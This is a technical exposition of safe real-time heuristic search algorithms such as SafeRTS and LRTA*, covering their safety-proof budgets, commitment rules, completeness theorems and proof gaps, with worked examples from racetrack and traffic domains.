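The planner cannot tell in advance how many expansions a proof will take, or whether the chosen state has one at all. SafeRTS therefore gives each stage a budget, which starts at 10 expansions. If a proof fails, it doubles the budget for the next exploration stage and the proof stage that follows. If a proof succeeds, it resets the budget to 10. Here is part of a round with a bound of 100 expansions:

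| Stage | Stage budget | Expansions used | Left in the round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore by f | 10 | 10 | 90 | finds a promising frontier state, T |
| Try to prove T safe | 10 | 10 | 80 | fails, so the budget doubles to 20 |
| Explore by f | 20 | 20 | 60 | finds a new promising state, U |
| Try to prove U safe | 20 | 6 | 54 | succeeds, so the budget resets to 10 |

The next exploration stage will use 10 of the remaining 54 expansions. The two kinds of stage keep alternating until the round has used all 100 expansions. The planner then learns new h values and backs up comfort.

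The failed proof does not show that T is unsafe. T still has the lowest f on the frontier after the proof stage, so the next exploration stage starts by expanding it, and U may turn out to be one of its descendants. If so, the proof for U makes T comfortable too.

If every proof in the round failed, the stages would use 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 expansions, so the planner would attempt only two proofs. If every proof succeeded after one expansion, it would complete nine proofs. A proof stage never gets a larger budget than the exploration stage before it, so SafeRTS spends at least half of its expansions on exploration, as *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* notes.

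With a fixed budget of 10, the planner would make at least five attempts, but it could never complete a proof that needed more than 10 expansions, which would rule out many useful proofs, such as those from high altitudes in Airspace. Doubling the budget lets the planner try small budgets first and use larger ones only after those fail. The starting value of 10 is as arbitrary as the depth limit in simple safe search, although doubling makes it matter less.

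SafeRTS doubles the budget after any failed proof, even one that took only three expansions to show that the state is unsafe. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* points out that SafeRTS uses a proof's result only when the proof succeeds.

### What the planner keeps from a proof

SafeRTS builds a separate search tree for each proof and does not add the proof's states to the main tree, because costs in the two trees mean different things. In the main tree, g is the cost from the agent's current state. A proof starts from a frontier state and searches for a safe state, so it may reach a state by a very roundabout route from the agent.

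Cserna and colleagues keep states found during a safety proof out of the main search tree because their g values might be too high, which could cause errors in the learning step. Suppose the frontier state U is 5 steps from the agent, and the safety proof reaches another state, W, after 6 more. If the planner added W to the main tree, it would record g(W) = 11, even though an unexplored route might reach W in only 4 steps. If such a route existed and h(W) = 3, the search would rank W at f = 14 instead of 7 until it found the shorter route. The proof that SafeRTS reaches a goal also relies on the main tree being built in the order in which A* expands states.

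Because the trees are separate, the planner expands some states twice. For example, when a proof for T fails after 10 expansions, the exploration stage that follows expands T again. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* criticises SafeRTS for this and proposes a redesign, RTFS, which starts its proofs only after exploration has finished.

When a proof succeeds, the planner marks every state on the path from U to the safe state as comfortable and stores these marks for later rounds. The g values from the last round go out of date once the agent moves, but the marks remain valid because a state's path to safety does not depend on where the agent is. In traffic, a state includes the positions of the obstacles, so a mark applies to a cell at a particular moment and not to the cell in general.

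Recording which states are comfortable shortens later proofs, since a proof can end at any comfortable state. Suppose the planner has already found that a car at speed 4 in a certain cell can stop. If it later tries to prove that a car at speed 5 is safe, and that car can brake into the same cell at speed 4, the proof takes one expansion instead of five.

The stored marks also preserve the agent's backup plan. Suppose the agent moves to U and a new round begins there. The first expansion generates the next state on the path to safety, which is already marked, so the agent has a safe action before the planner proves any more states safe. Without the stored marks, the planner would have to find the same path again each round, and it might not do so within a short time bound.

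The pseudocode in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* shows that SafeRTS also backs up comfort from safe states it happens to generate during exploration. It therefore notices safe states in the same way as S0, and finds more through its proofs.

### Two commitment rules

At the end of a round, the agent may know of several comfortable states and has to choose one to move to. Cserna and colleagues tried SafeRTS with two rules. Safe-toward-best, described above, picks the deepest comfortable state on the path to the frontier state with the lowest f. The other rule, best-safe, picks the safe state that the exploration search expanded most recently, regardless of the frontier. That search expands states in order of f.

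In an example search tree with two branches, the agent is at R and every step costs 1. One branch goes from R through P and Q to a frontier state X, with f = 6. The other goes from R through M and N to a frontier state Y, with f = 8. The predicate marks N as safe. It does not mark P, but the planner has found a safety proof for P that leads to a safe state outside the tree. The planner has found no path to safety from Q or X.

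Safe-toward-best starts with X because it has the lower f. Q is not comfortable, so the rule goes back to P, and the agent moves one step along the first branch. Best-safe looks for safe states that the search has expanded and finds only N, so the agent moves two steps along the second branch, even though the first looks better for reaching the goal. If the proof for P had failed, safe-toward-best would have found no comfortable state on the way to X, so it would have tried Y and also chosen N.

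In the racetrack domain, P could be a moving car with enough room to stop, and N a stationary car elsewhere on the track. Under safe-toward-best, the car can keep moving as long as it has a planned way to stop. Under best-safe, it has to follow its chosen path to a stop before starting the next one, because the predicate marks only stationary cars as safe. Cserna and colleagues found that SafeRTS seemed to do slightly better with safe-toward-best, but their proof that it eventually reaches a goal assumes best-safe.

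Either rule can shorten the agent's next round of planning. Suppose the planner can perform 100 expansions per action. If LSS-LRTA* commits to a path of eight steps, it has 800 expansions for the next round. If the deepest comfortable state on that path is only three steps along, a cautious agent commits to just those three steps and has 300 expansions. Finding few safety proofs in one round can therefore leave less time to find them in the next.

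### When the agent finds no safe action

Any of these algorithms can fail to find a safe action in a given round. When simple safe search or S0 finds none, the agent heads for the frontier state with the lowest f, as it would under ordinary LSS-LRTA*. Cserna gives this rule for simple safe search, and S0 chooses its moves in the same way.

SafeRTS instead checks whether the agent has an identity action, one that leaves it in exactly the same state. A stationary car has one, since it can choose not to accelerate. If so, the agent takes it, and the planner keeps adding to the same search tree in the next round. It can reuse the tree because the agent has not moved, so all the g values are still correct. With 100 expansions per round, if the agent stays put for three rounds, the planner will have made 400 expansions in the same tree by the end of the fourth. Staying put adds to the goal achievement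 time, but it lets the planner look farther ahead than it could within the time bound for a single action.

Waiting in a bunker counts as a safe action because the agent is still in the bunker afterwards, and so in a safe state. It is not strictly an identity action, because the state changes as the obstacles move, so the planner has to start a new tree from the new state.

If there is neither a safe action nor an identity action, SafeRTS stops and reports that it has found no safe path. An agent that starts in a comfortable state and has stored the path to safety should not be in this position, but some of the traffic problems start the agent outside a bunker, where it may not know a path to one. Stopping the planner does not stop a moving car or the obstacles around it, so for an agent that can't stand still, S0's rule of heading for the frontier state with the lowest f seems more sensible.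 That state may have a path to safety that the planner had no time to find.

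## When is the agent guaranteed to stay comfortable?

An agent that sometimes finds no safe action can end up in a dead end, so it matters when a planner can rule this out. Cserna and colleagues prove several theorems about this. Theorem 1 applies to any conservative algorithm, and has two premises:

- The agent starts in a comfortable state.
- From every comfortable state, the algorithm's lookahead reaches another comfortable state.

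If both premises hold, the agent stays comfortable. By the second premise, the lookahead reaches at least one comfortable state, and the first step towards that state is a safe action. A conservative algorithm moves to an uncomfortable state only when it has found no safe action, so the agent never makes such a move.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the second premise. Theorem 2 replaces that premise with two more concrete conditions for simple safe search, which starts each round with a breadth-first search to depth k. Every comfortable state must have a comfortable descendant at most k steps away, and the planner must have enough expansions to complete the breadth-first search.

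The condition on expansions is hard to meet with k = 10, the value used in the tests. In traffic, a complete search takes up to 670 expansions. In racetrack, a stationary car on an open track can reach 249,001 states within nine steps, all of which a complete search to depth 10 would have to expand. With 1,000 expansions, the planner could complete a search only to depth 4. The search often stops much sooner, but the theorem must cover the case where the only safe state is ten steps away.

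Cserna and colleagues argue that Theorem 2 still applies in both domains if the agent starts in a safe state. An agent in a bunker can wait there, and a stationary car can stay stationary, so every safe state has a safe successor. The agent then leaves a safe state only when it has a path to another one.

This argument is less convincing once the agent has started moving. Suppose an agent in traffic, searching by f, finds a bunker 13 steps away and takes one step towards it. The bunker is now 12 steps away, so a breadth-first search to depth 10 won't generate it. The search by f may find it again, but Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee that.

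### Remembering the path

If the planner had stored the path to the bunker, it would not need to find the bunker again. Suppose the agent is in a comfortable state and has stored a path from there to a safe state. The next state on that path is also comfortable, so moving to it is a safe action. The agent can take that action or any other safe action the search has found. Either way, it reaches a comfortable state with a known path to safety, and the same reasoning applies again. At the end of a stored path, the agent needs a way to remain safe, such as waiting in the bunker.

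A remembered path can therefore replace the second premise of Theorem 1, so the agent's comfort no longer depends on the size of the lookahead. Even a planner with one expansion per round could keep the agent comfortable, although the agent would probably make little progress.

S0 and SafeRTS come close to this because they store which states are comfortable, but neither has an explicit rule to follow the stored path when the search finds nothing better. They look for comfortable states along the paths to frontier states, and the stored path might not be part of any of them.

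S0 also has no separate rule for standing still. If the search from a stationary car finds no other state in which the car can stop, S0 sends it towards the frontier state with the lowest f, where the car may be moving fast with no known way to stop. Not accelerating would be safe, but it leads back to the car's current state, which the search has already expanded, so it doesn't appear on the frontier. This may be one reason S0 lost agents in racetrack despite storing comfort.

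A stored path is useful only while the planner's predictions remain correct. In his dissertation, Cserna describes SafeTLP, a planner for city driving that discards its search graph after every round because other road users or unexpected obstacles may have invalidated it. SafeTLP first finds a fast trajectory, then looks for a way to stop from the last state on it. If that fails, it works backward one state at a time to the car's current state. If every attempt fails, it searches the whole state space. This guarantees that it will find a safe plan if one exists, but the search may take longer than a real-time agent has.

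### The premises behind SafeRTS

Theorem 4 covers SafeRTS with the best-safe rule, which sends the agent all the way to a marked state. Until the agent reaches a goal, it always moves to a different safe state. The states along the way may be unmarked, but they are comfortable because the agent knows the rest of the path.

Cserna and colleagues state six premises for their results about SafeRTS, numbered A0 to A5:

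| Premise | What it contributes | Racetrack | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: The state space is finite. | A search that keeps growing cannot go on forever without reaching a goal. | Holds | Holds, because the obstacles' positions eventually repeat |
| A1: The heuristic h is admissible and consistent. | Learned h values never exceed the true costs. | Holds | Holds |
| A2: Every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. | The agent cannot go round a loop at no cost. | Holds | Holds |
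| A3: The start and the goals are safe. | The agent begins in a safe state, and the search has another one to find. | Holds if the car starts at rest and the predicate also marks goals | Fails when the agent starts outside a bunker |
| A4: A goal is reachable from every safe state. | Moving to a safe state never cuts the agent off from the goal. | Holds unless walls block the goal | Not guaranteed |
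| A5: Every safe state has an identity action. | The agent can stay where it is while the search continues. | Holds | Fails, because the obstacles move while the agent waits |

The proof of Theorem 4 begins with an agent in a safe state, as A3 requires. If the exploration search expands another safe state, the agent moves to one. Otherwise, the agent takes its identity action, and the planner continues expanding the same search tree in the next round. By A3 and A4, some goal is both safe and reachable, so in a finite state space the search must eventually expand a safe state, even if that state is the goal.

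This argument doesn't depend on A1 or A2, which are needed for the proof that the agent reaches a goal. The number of expansions per round doesn't matter either, since a slow planner only makes the agent wait longer. The safety proofs that distinguish SafeRTS from S0 are also unnecessary. Best-safe considers only marked states that the exploration search has expanded, so the theorem would still hold if d_safe were useless.

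A4 is the same condition as having a strong predicate, and it is hard to check in general. If a predicate marked every state the agent could enter, A4 would mean the problem had no dead ends. *The FF Planning System* proves that deciding this is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known. In racetrack, the user can avoid the computation by reasoning about how the car moves.

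Traffic does not satisfy all the premises, and Cserna and colleagues acknowledge that only one of their two domains does. Some runs start outside a bunker. If the start corner was as likely as any other cell to be a bunker, only about one run in ten started in a safe state. An agent in the corner has fewer cells nearby than one in the middle of the grid. Ignoring obstacles, the chance that at least one other cell is a bunker is about 61 per cent within three steps of the corner and 88 per cent within five. An agent that starts outside a bunker becomes comfortable once it finds a path to one, but no theorem guarantees that it will find a path in time.

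In traffic, where A5 fails, an agent in a bunker can still stay comfortable by waiting. But the planner has to start a new search tree after each wait, so waiting doesn't let it search as deeply as Theorem 4 requires.

The agent could get around this by committing to several waiting steps at once. Suppose the planner has 100 expansions per action. If the agent commits to waiting ten steps, the planner can predict where the obstacles will be at the end and spend 1,000 expansions searching from that state. This works only because the obstacles in traffic are predictable.

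Some agents cannot wait. Cserna's example is a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving. It could perhaps circle instead. If nothing else in the state changed, it would return to the same state after each circuit, and the planner could then continue a search that started from there.

### Why no algorithm is safe in every domain

Some assumptions are unavoidable, because no algorithm can keep the agent safe in every domain and none can reach a goal in every domain (Theorem 11).

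The proof uses a one-way path that forks. One branch leads to the only goal and the other to a dead end. The agent cannot turn back or stand still, so it has to choose correctly at the fork.

Suppose the planner can perform 10 expansions before it must choose a branch. We put 11 states at the start of each branch and give corresponding states on the two branches the same values of h and d_safe. The planner uses one expansion on the fork. Even if it uses the other nine on a single branch, it generates only the first 10 states there, so it finds no difference between the branches and must break the tie arbitrarily. We put the goal on the branch it doesn't choose.

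A faster computer would not solve the problem, and neither would saving up search time on the way to the fork, because we can make the branches longer than the agent can search in total before it has to choose.

Weinman's *Online Search*, a reading exercise for an artificial intelligence course, quotes the course textbook's similar claim that "no algorithm can avoid dead ends in all state spaces". If two state spaces look the same to an agent, it has to make the same decision in both, even if that decision is fatal in one of them. The textbook's agent is exploring a world it does not know in advance, whereas the agent in Theorem 11 has a complete model but not enough time to search it.

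An algorithm that chooses at random can also fail. It has no branch it is certain to reject, but we can still put the goal on whichever branch it is less likely to choose. Because the agent can't leave a dead end to try again, it fails at least half the time at one such fork, and its chance of getting through ten in a row is at most 1 in 1,024.

Letting the agent wait is a better reply. If the fork has an identity action, the agent can stay there while the planner expands the fork and all 22 look-alike states. At 10 expansions per round, a search that kept its tree between rounds would generate the goal by the third round. Longer branches would only make the agent wait longer, because the branches in any particular domain are finite.

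This is why the counterexample leaves out the identity action. If the user marks the fork and the goal as safe, the example can satisfy every premise except A5. It also doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, because the agent at the fork doesn't already know a path to safety that it could follow. Waiting would not help the textbook's explorer in the same way, since more computation can't reveal parts of the world that are missing from its model.

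*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* uses a milder version of the fork to criticise some benchmarks. Both branches lead to the goal, but one is a much better route. Such benchmarks mostly measure luck, because the planner cannot tell which branch is better until it is too late to switch. The Airspace domain reduces the problem by connecting each altitude to the ones above and below, so a single uninformed choice rarely decides the outcome.

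### The proofs and the tests use different versions

Theorem 4 assumes the best-safe rule, but the reported experiments with SafeRTS use safe-toward-best. Cserna and colleagues describe the agent's success in racetrack as expected from their completeness theorem, but that theorem also assumes best-safe, so its proof does not cover the version of the algorithm they tested.

Under best-safe, the agent ends each committed path in a marked state, where it can use its identity action if the next search finds nothing. Under safe-toward-best, a car may still be moving at the end of its committed path. If the next search finds no new safe action, the car has to follow the path it already has.

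To protect the agent, best-safe therefore relies on being able to wait, while safe-toward-best relies on remembering a path. The argument about remembered paths suggests that safe-toward-best could have its own guarantee if the planner always fell back on the stored path. Cserna and colleagues do not state or prove this, although SafeRTS with safe-toward-best never failed in their tests.

### Comfort depends on the predicate and the model

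Even when every premise of Theorem 1 holds, the agent is only guaranteed to know a path to a state that the user has marked as safe, and that state may be a dead end. The right safety predicate can also depend on the setting. Cserna treats a stopped car as safe in city driving, but notes that on a highway the car might need to pull over to the side of the road. If the predicate marked every stationary car as safe, the agent could stop in a fast lane and the guarantee would still hold.

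The theorems also assume that each action has exactly the result the planner predicts. In the earlier example, a car at speed 4 has exactly 6 free cells ahead, just enough to stop. If the road is icy and the first attempt to brake has no effect, the car moves 4 cells. It has 2 free cells left and needs 6, so it will crash whatever it does next.

The car would have needed 10 free cells to survive one failed attempt to brake. By definition, though, an agent is comfortable if it has a path to safety, even one that leaves no room for error. A user who wants a margin has to build it into the predicate or the model, for example by making the planner assume that the brakes are weaker than they are.

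## Does a cautious agent still reach the goal?

An agent can stay comfortable without ever reaching the goal. In the traffic domain it could wait in a bunker forever, and in the racetrack domain the car could stay parked. Cserna and colleagues call the trade-off between staying comfortable and reaching the goal unavoidable. If the lookahead is too small to find a comfortable state closer to a goal, the agent stays comfortable and never reaches one. Completeness, the guarantee that the agent eventually reaches a goal, therefore needs a separate proof.

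An agent can also keep moving and never reach the goal. Suppose a car is parked in lay-by A, one step from lay-by B, and can drive between the two in either direction. A one-way road leads from A to the goal, 50 steps away, and the car can't stop anywhere along it. The safety predicate marks A, B and the goal as safe. This domain has no dead ends, and we can make the heuristic exact, with h(A) = 50 and h(B) = 51. LSS-LRTA* would drive straight to the goal.

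Simple safe search with 20 expansions per action never starts the car down the road to the goal. From A, it searches about 20 steps along the road and finds nowhere to stop, so it can't prove that any state on the road is safe. The only other comfortable state it has found is B, so the car drives there. The way from B to the goal leads back through A, which is comfortable, so the car returns to A and the cycle repeats. These trips don't change h, because it is already exact.

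The car keeps rejecting the move that h favours because the planner hasn't shown that move to be safe. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* describes the underlying difficulty as a conflict of objectives. Earlier real-time methods put all their search effort into minimising the cost to the goal, but a single objective can't provide both completeness and a short goal achievement time.

### When simple safe search is complete

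Theorem 3 gives four conditions under which simple safe search always reaches a goal:

- The heuristic h is consistent.
- Every action costs at least some fixed positive amount.
- A goal is reachable from every state.
- Looking k steps ahead is always enough to prove that the most attractive action is safe.

The most attractive action is the one that LSS-LRTA* would take. If the planner can always prove that action safe, the agent always takes it. Simple safe search then behaves like LSS-LRTA* with a somewhat smaller lookahead and has the same guarantee.

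The fourth condition fails at the lay-by, where the most attractive action is to join the road. It can also fail in racetrack. A car at speed k needs at least k steps to stop, and Cserna and colleagues conclude that a car using simple safe search will never accelerate beyond speed k − 1. In their tests k = 10, so the limit is 9, no matter how much better higher speeds look according to h.

The third condition limits Theorem 3 more, because it rules out dead ends altogether. The theorem's guarantee that a cautious agent will reach the goal therefore applies only in domains where caution is unnecessary, which excludes both traffic and racetrack.

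### Why SafeRTS eventually arrives

The corresponding result for SafeRTS, Theorem 10, does allow dead ends. It assumes premises A0 to A5 from the previous section and the best-safe rule, which sends the agent only to safe states that the search has expanded. By Theorem 4, the agent can't stay put forever, and Theorems 5 to 9 rule out traveling around the same few safe states forever.

SafeRTS uses the learning rule of LSS-LRTA*, so a heuristic h that starts out admissible and consistent remains so (Theorem 5). Its estimates therefore never exceed the true cost of reaching a goal.

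The next step is to show when a move must raise an estimate. Older proofs could assume that the agent moves to the best-looking successor, but a cautious agent often doesn't. Theorem 7 needs only that the agent moves from its current state a to some state b that the search has expanded. If the path from a to b costs c(a, b), and

h(a) < c(a, b) + h(b)

then the learning step raises h(a). The reason is that A* with a consistent h expands states in order of increasing f. Since it has already expanded b, f(b) = c(a, b) + h(b) is no higher than the lowest f left on the frontier. The learning step sets h(a) to that lowest frontier f, so the new h(a) is at least c(a, b) + h(b), which is more than the old one.

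A move can therefore leave h(a) unchanged only if h falls by at least the cost of the move. h can't fall on every move of a loop, because the agent ends where it started, so every loop raises at least one estimate (Theorem 8). Suppose h(A) = 30 and h(B) = 29 for the two lay-bys. Driving from A to B costs 1 and h falls by 1, so h(A) need not change. Driving back also costs 1, but h goes up, so the learning step raises h(B) to at least 31. On the next trip from A, h(A) is 30 and 1 + h(B) is at least 32, so h(A) must rise too.

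The two estimates can't exceed the true costs, which are 50 and 51, so they can rise by at most 42 in total. All the numbers here are whole, so each increase is at least 1 and the car can make at most 42 round trips.

With fractional costs, the increases in the agent's cost estimates might shrink to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and never add up to more than 1. This cannot happen because every increase has a fixed minimum size (Theorem 6). An agent that moved forever within a finite set of non-goal states would loop infinitely often, and infinitely many increases of at least that size would push some estimate above the true cost. Since no estimate can exceed the true cost, the agent cannot stay in such a set forever (Theorem 9). It always remains in safe states from which a goal is reachable, and it could only avoid reaching a goal by staying in such a set forever, so it eventually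 reaches one (Theorem 10).

Best-safe treats the lay-by, B, differently. With the exact h, the states on the road have f = 50 and B has f = 52, so A* expands the road first and leaves B on the frontier, where best-safe can't choose it. The car stays at A while the search tree grows. SafeRTS spends at least 10 of its 20 expansions per round on exploration, so the search reaches the goal within six rounds and the car sets off. If h started too low, the search might expand B early, and the car would then drive there. But each round trip would raise the estimates, until B's f was too high for the search to expand B before the goal.

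### Can the increases shrink towards zero?

Cserna and colleagues prove Theorem 6 by counting. Every learned value is an original h value plus the costs of the actions on some path. They argue that no action appears more than once on a shortest path, so there are only finitely many possible sums and finitely many differences between them. The smallest positive difference is the minimum amount by which a learned value can increase.

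The claim that each action appears only once is wrong when the agent learns over several rounds. Suppose h is 0 at both lay-bys, A and B, but exact on the road, and LSS-LRTA* expands one state per round. At A the agent learns h(A) = 1 + h(B) = 1 and drives to B. There it learns h(B) = 1 + h(A) = 2 and drives back to A, where it learns h(A) = 3, and so on. By the time h(A) is 9, it is the sum of nine steps between A and B, five of them from A to B. A planner that expands both lay-bys in one round would avoid this, but the problem would return in a pocket larger than its lookahead.

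Thomas and Ruml (2025) describe the same ping-pong effect in *Real-time Cost-algebraic Heuristic Search*. In their example, the agent goes back and forth between two states because the only way out has a high estimate, k. It may need about k/2 updates at one of the two states before it leaves.

The following argument, which Cserna and colleagues do not give, repairs Theorem 6 for the states that matter. By Theorem 5, a learned value never exceeds the true cost of reaching a goal, and by premise A2, every action costs at least some fixed amount. Together these limit how many actions can contribute to a learned value. If reaching the goal from a state costs 50 and the cheapest action costs 0.5, the state's estimate can include at most 100 actions, counting repeats. A finite state space contains finitely many routes of up to 100 actions, so there are again finitely many possible sums of action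 costs and a smallest positive difference between them.

The limit on the number of actions is essential because, without it, differences in route cost could be arbitrarily small. On a grid where straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2, the cost of seven straight moves differs from that of five diagonal ones by about 0.071. For seventeen straight moves and twelve diagonal ones, the difference is about 0.029.

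The repair doesn't work for dead ends, where the true cost is infinite and the estimates can rise without limit. Theorem 9 doesn't depend on the repair there, because under best-safe the agent stops only in safe states, and by A4 a goal is reachable from every safe state. Thomas and Ruml limit the routes in the same way in their proof, counting only those whose cost is low enough to support an admissible estimate.

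### An algorithm that can cycle forever

There is a more serious gap in the much older proof for Korf's LRTA*, which corrects only the heuristic estimate for the agent's current state. Thomas and Ruml (2026) show that LRTA*, as Korf first described it, can cycle forever even when a goal is reachable from every state. They believe they are the first to point this out.

Their example is a row of six states with these estimates:

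| State | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Each step has weight 1, and the agent starts at d and can reach the goal only by leaving through a or f. The heuristic is admissible, but it is inconsistent because it drops by 4 over the single step from a to b. The planner looks two steps ahead.

From d, LRTA* expands d, c and e, which puts b and f on the frontier. The total for b is 2 + 1 = 3, and for f, 2 + 5 = 7. LRTA* updates h(d) to the lower total, which leaves it at 3, and moves one step towards b, to c. The row is symmetric, so from c the best frontier state is e, also with a total of 3. LRTA* leaves h(c) at 3 and moves back to d. No estimate has changed, so the agent repeats these two moves forever. It never stands on b or e, so it never corrects their misleading values.

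The original proof borrowed an argument from a related algorithm, RTA*. That argument requires the value written into the old state to be strictly greater than the value of the new state. But here LRTA* writes 3 into d and moves to c, which also has the value 3.

The counterexample needs both an inconsistent heuristic and a lookahead deeper than one step. Rivera, Illanes and colleagues (2014), in *Reconnection with the Ideal Tree*, say that LRTA* is complete when the heuristic is consistent, and Thomas and Ruml agree. The counterexample does not affect SafeRTS, because premise A1 requires a consistent heuristic. SafeRTS also corrects the heuristic value of every state it expands. In the row above, the LSS-LRTA* learning rule would raise h(e) from 1 to 4 after expanding the same three states.

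Thomas and Ruml repair LRTA* with a rule called pathmax. If the agent's route to the goal passes through c, it must cost at least 1 + h(c), whatever the estimate at b. So for each path to the frontier, pathmax takes the highest value of cost so far plus h anywhere along the path after the current state. It then sets the current state's estimate to the lowest of these path values, and the agent takes the first step of the path that has it. Continuing their example gives:

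| Agent at | Value of the path to the left | Value of the path to the right | New estimate | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | through c: max(1 + 3, 2 + 1) = 4 | through e: max(1 + 1, 2 + 5) = 7 | h(d) = 4 | to c |
| c | through b: max(1 + 1, 2 + 5) = 7 | through d: max(1 + 4, 2 + 1) = 5 | h(c) = 5 | to d |
| d | through c: max(1 + 5, 2 + 1) = 6 | through e: 7 | h(d) = 6 | to c |
| c | through b: 7 | through d: max(1 + 6, 2 + 1) = 7 | h(c) = 7 | to b or d |

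If the agent picks b, it is on its way to a. If it picks d, the path through c now has a value of 8 and the path through e still has 7, so the agent moves to e, towards f.

The agent must choose its moves using the same corrected values it learns from. If it learned with pathmax but compared b and f by their plain totals of 3 and 7, h(c) and h(d) would rise to 7 and stay there, and the agent would move between c and d forever.

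Small differences in the learning rule also matter. Thomas and Ruml say that Bulitko and Lee's framework already uses this approach, under the name "max of min". Bulitko's *Learning for Adaptive Real-time Search* defines a rule of that form differently. It takes the lowest total at each depth of the lookahead, then the highest of those. At d the lowest totals are 2 at depth one and 3 at depth two, so h(d) would stay at 3. The agent would therefore keep cycling if this rule were the only change to LRTA*. Bulitko's algorithm, with its weight on travel cost set to 1, escapes because it also moves differently. It goes straight to e, whose total of 2 is below h(d), finds nothing better nearby, and raises h(e) to at least 4.

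### What learning and commitment have to provide

Because completeness depends on how learning and commitment interact, a researcher who changes one part of an algorithm may have to prove completeness again. Thomas and Ruml developed two frameworks to avoid this, CaRLA (2025), which generalises LSS-LRTA*, and CaRTA (2026), which generalises LRTA*. Any algorithm that meets the requirements of either framework is complete.

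| | CaRLA | CaRTA |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Correct every expanded state, until each estimate equals the lowest successor total | Correct at least the current state, by pathmax |
| Commitment | Move any distance towards a frontier state whose h is below the learned h of the current state | Take the first step of the path with the lowest f |

CaRLA has stricter rules for learning than CaRTA but looser rules for commitment. It requires the agent to head for the lowest-cost goal in the local search space, if there is one. CaRTA leaves more time for lookahead, since the planner may correct just one estimate per round, but the agent has no choice of direction. Both frameworks cover costs that are not ordinary numbers, such as arrival times that depend on when the agent leaves. According to the 2026 analysis, two published planners for moving obstacles have the same flaw as LRTA*.

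The proof for CaRTA resembles the one for SafeRTS. In every round, either the current state's estimate rises or the agent moves to a state with a lower estimate. If the agent were confined to some set of states forever, it would keep returning to the state with the lowest estimate in the set. It couldn't move to a lower estimate, so that state's estimate would have to rise. The lowest estimate would keep rising until a state outside the set looked better, and the agent would leave.

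CaRLA doesn't require an admissible heuristic at the start. If an agent were stuck in a set of states, repeated learning would first lower the estimates that were too high relative to the states just outside the set, then raise the ones that were too low until the agent left. But an overestimate can still make the agent miss a better route. In one of Thomas and Ruml's examples, the direct step to the goal costs 3, while a route through an intermediate state costs 2. The intermediate state's estimate is 5, but its true distance is 1. With one expansion, the agent takes the direct step and never discovers the mistake. This is consistent with completeness, which guarantees only that the agent reaches the goal.

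### Do the safe commitment rules qualify?

Neither framework covers safety, so whether the safe algorithms meet the frameworks' requirements can only be inferred from the definitions. SafeRTS corrects every expanded state, as CaRLA requires. The remaining question is whether it also meets the requirement on commitment.

Safe-toward-best meets CaRLA's rule whenever it finds a comfortable state on the path to the frontier state with the lowest f. The current state's learned h equals that lowest f, which includes the cost of reaching the frontier state, so the frontier state's own h must be lower.

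If the agent has to fall back on another frontier state, that state's f may exceed the lowest f only by less than the cost of reaching it. In the earlier example with two branches, X had f = 6 and Y, three steps away, had f = 8. The learned h of the current state is 6 and h(Y) is 5, so heading for Y is allowed. At the lay-by, B is one step away and has f = 52, against a lowest f of 50. The learned h(A) is 50 and h(B) is 51, so driving to B breaks the rule. Simple safe search makes this move repeatedly.

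The pseudocode for SafeRTS seems to avoid that trap. It sends the agent to a safe predecessor of a frontier state. The search must already have expanded that predecessor, and it has not expanded B when the car is at A. Theorem 7 would then apply to safe-toward-best as well, but Theorem 4 would not, because the agent may still be moving at the end of its committed path. A completeness proof for safe-toward-best would have to cover that case.

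Theorem 10 covers best-safe, even though best-safe can break CaRLA's rule. When h starts too low and the search expands B, best-safe may send the car to B, which leads only back to A, so the car is not heading for any frontier state. Best-safe relies on the order in which A* expands states, while CaRLA allows almost any kind of lookahead and so has to restrict which moves the agent can make.

Neither can follow CaRTA's rule, which requires the agent to always take the first step towards the lowest f. A cautious agent must be free to refuse that step when it has no safety proof.

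Both frameworks assume that a goal is reachable from every state. Deleting every unsafe state from the graph would satisfy this assumption if the predicate is strong and marks the goals. But the planner doesn't know in advance which states are unsafe, and it can spend many rounds expanding dead ends that the agent never enters. So the frameworks do not replace the 2018 proof for a cautious agent in a domain with dead ends.

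### Scrubbing

None of these completeness theorems limits how long the agent may spend scrubbing, going back and forth while its estimates rise.

LRTA* with a one-step lookahead and steps that all cost 1 reaches the goal in at most (n² − n)/2 steps for n states, and some problems require that many (Sturtevant and Bulitko, 2016, *Scrubbing During Learning In Real-time Heuristic Search*). For 2,500 states, the number of cells in a 50 by 50 grid, the limit is about 3.1 million steps. Crossing an empty grid of that size from corner to corner takes 98 steps.

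Each step of LRTA* raises the estimates by at most 2 in total, so the amount the agent has to learn sets a lower bound on the number of steps it takes. On a two-dimensional map, the number of states within distance r grows in proportion to r², but the total amount of learning can grow in proportion to r³. If the map doubles in width and height, it has four times as many cells, but the agent may need eight times as many steps and so visit each cell twice as often on average.

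The result assumes unlucky tie-breaking, a sufficiently inaccurate heuristic with whole-number values, and moves that the agent can reverse. In a row of ten states where every tie goes towards the goal, the agent makes no unnecessary moves and arrives in 9 steps. In a row of 13 states where every tie goes the other way, it takes 20 steps to cover a distance of 12. Sturtevant and Bulitko also show that a deeper lookahead can avoid scrubbing altogether, but their experiments suggest that this is uncommon in practice.

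No comparable limit exists for SafeRTS, but the proof of Theorem 10 implies a rough one when all costs and estimates are whole numbers. Each loop raises some estimate by at least 1, so the number of loops can't exceed the sum of the true costs of reaching the goal from all safe states. With 2,500 safe states at an average distance of 50, that would allow up to 125,000 loops.

Rivera and colleagues note that video game developers may allow about a millisecond of computation per move for all the characters together. Real-time search can meet that limit, but developers tend to avoid the standard algorithms because the characters move back and forth as they learn. FRIT, the algorithm Rivera and colleagues propose, reduces the need for learning. It starts with a tree of paths to the goal, built as if unknown cells were clear. The agent follows the tree until it meets an obstacle, then searches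 for a way back onto it. In one version the agent stands still until that search succeeds, much as SafeRTS uses its identity action. In tests on game maps and mazes with tight time limits, FRIT outperformed the standard algorithm RTAA* by about a factor of ten.

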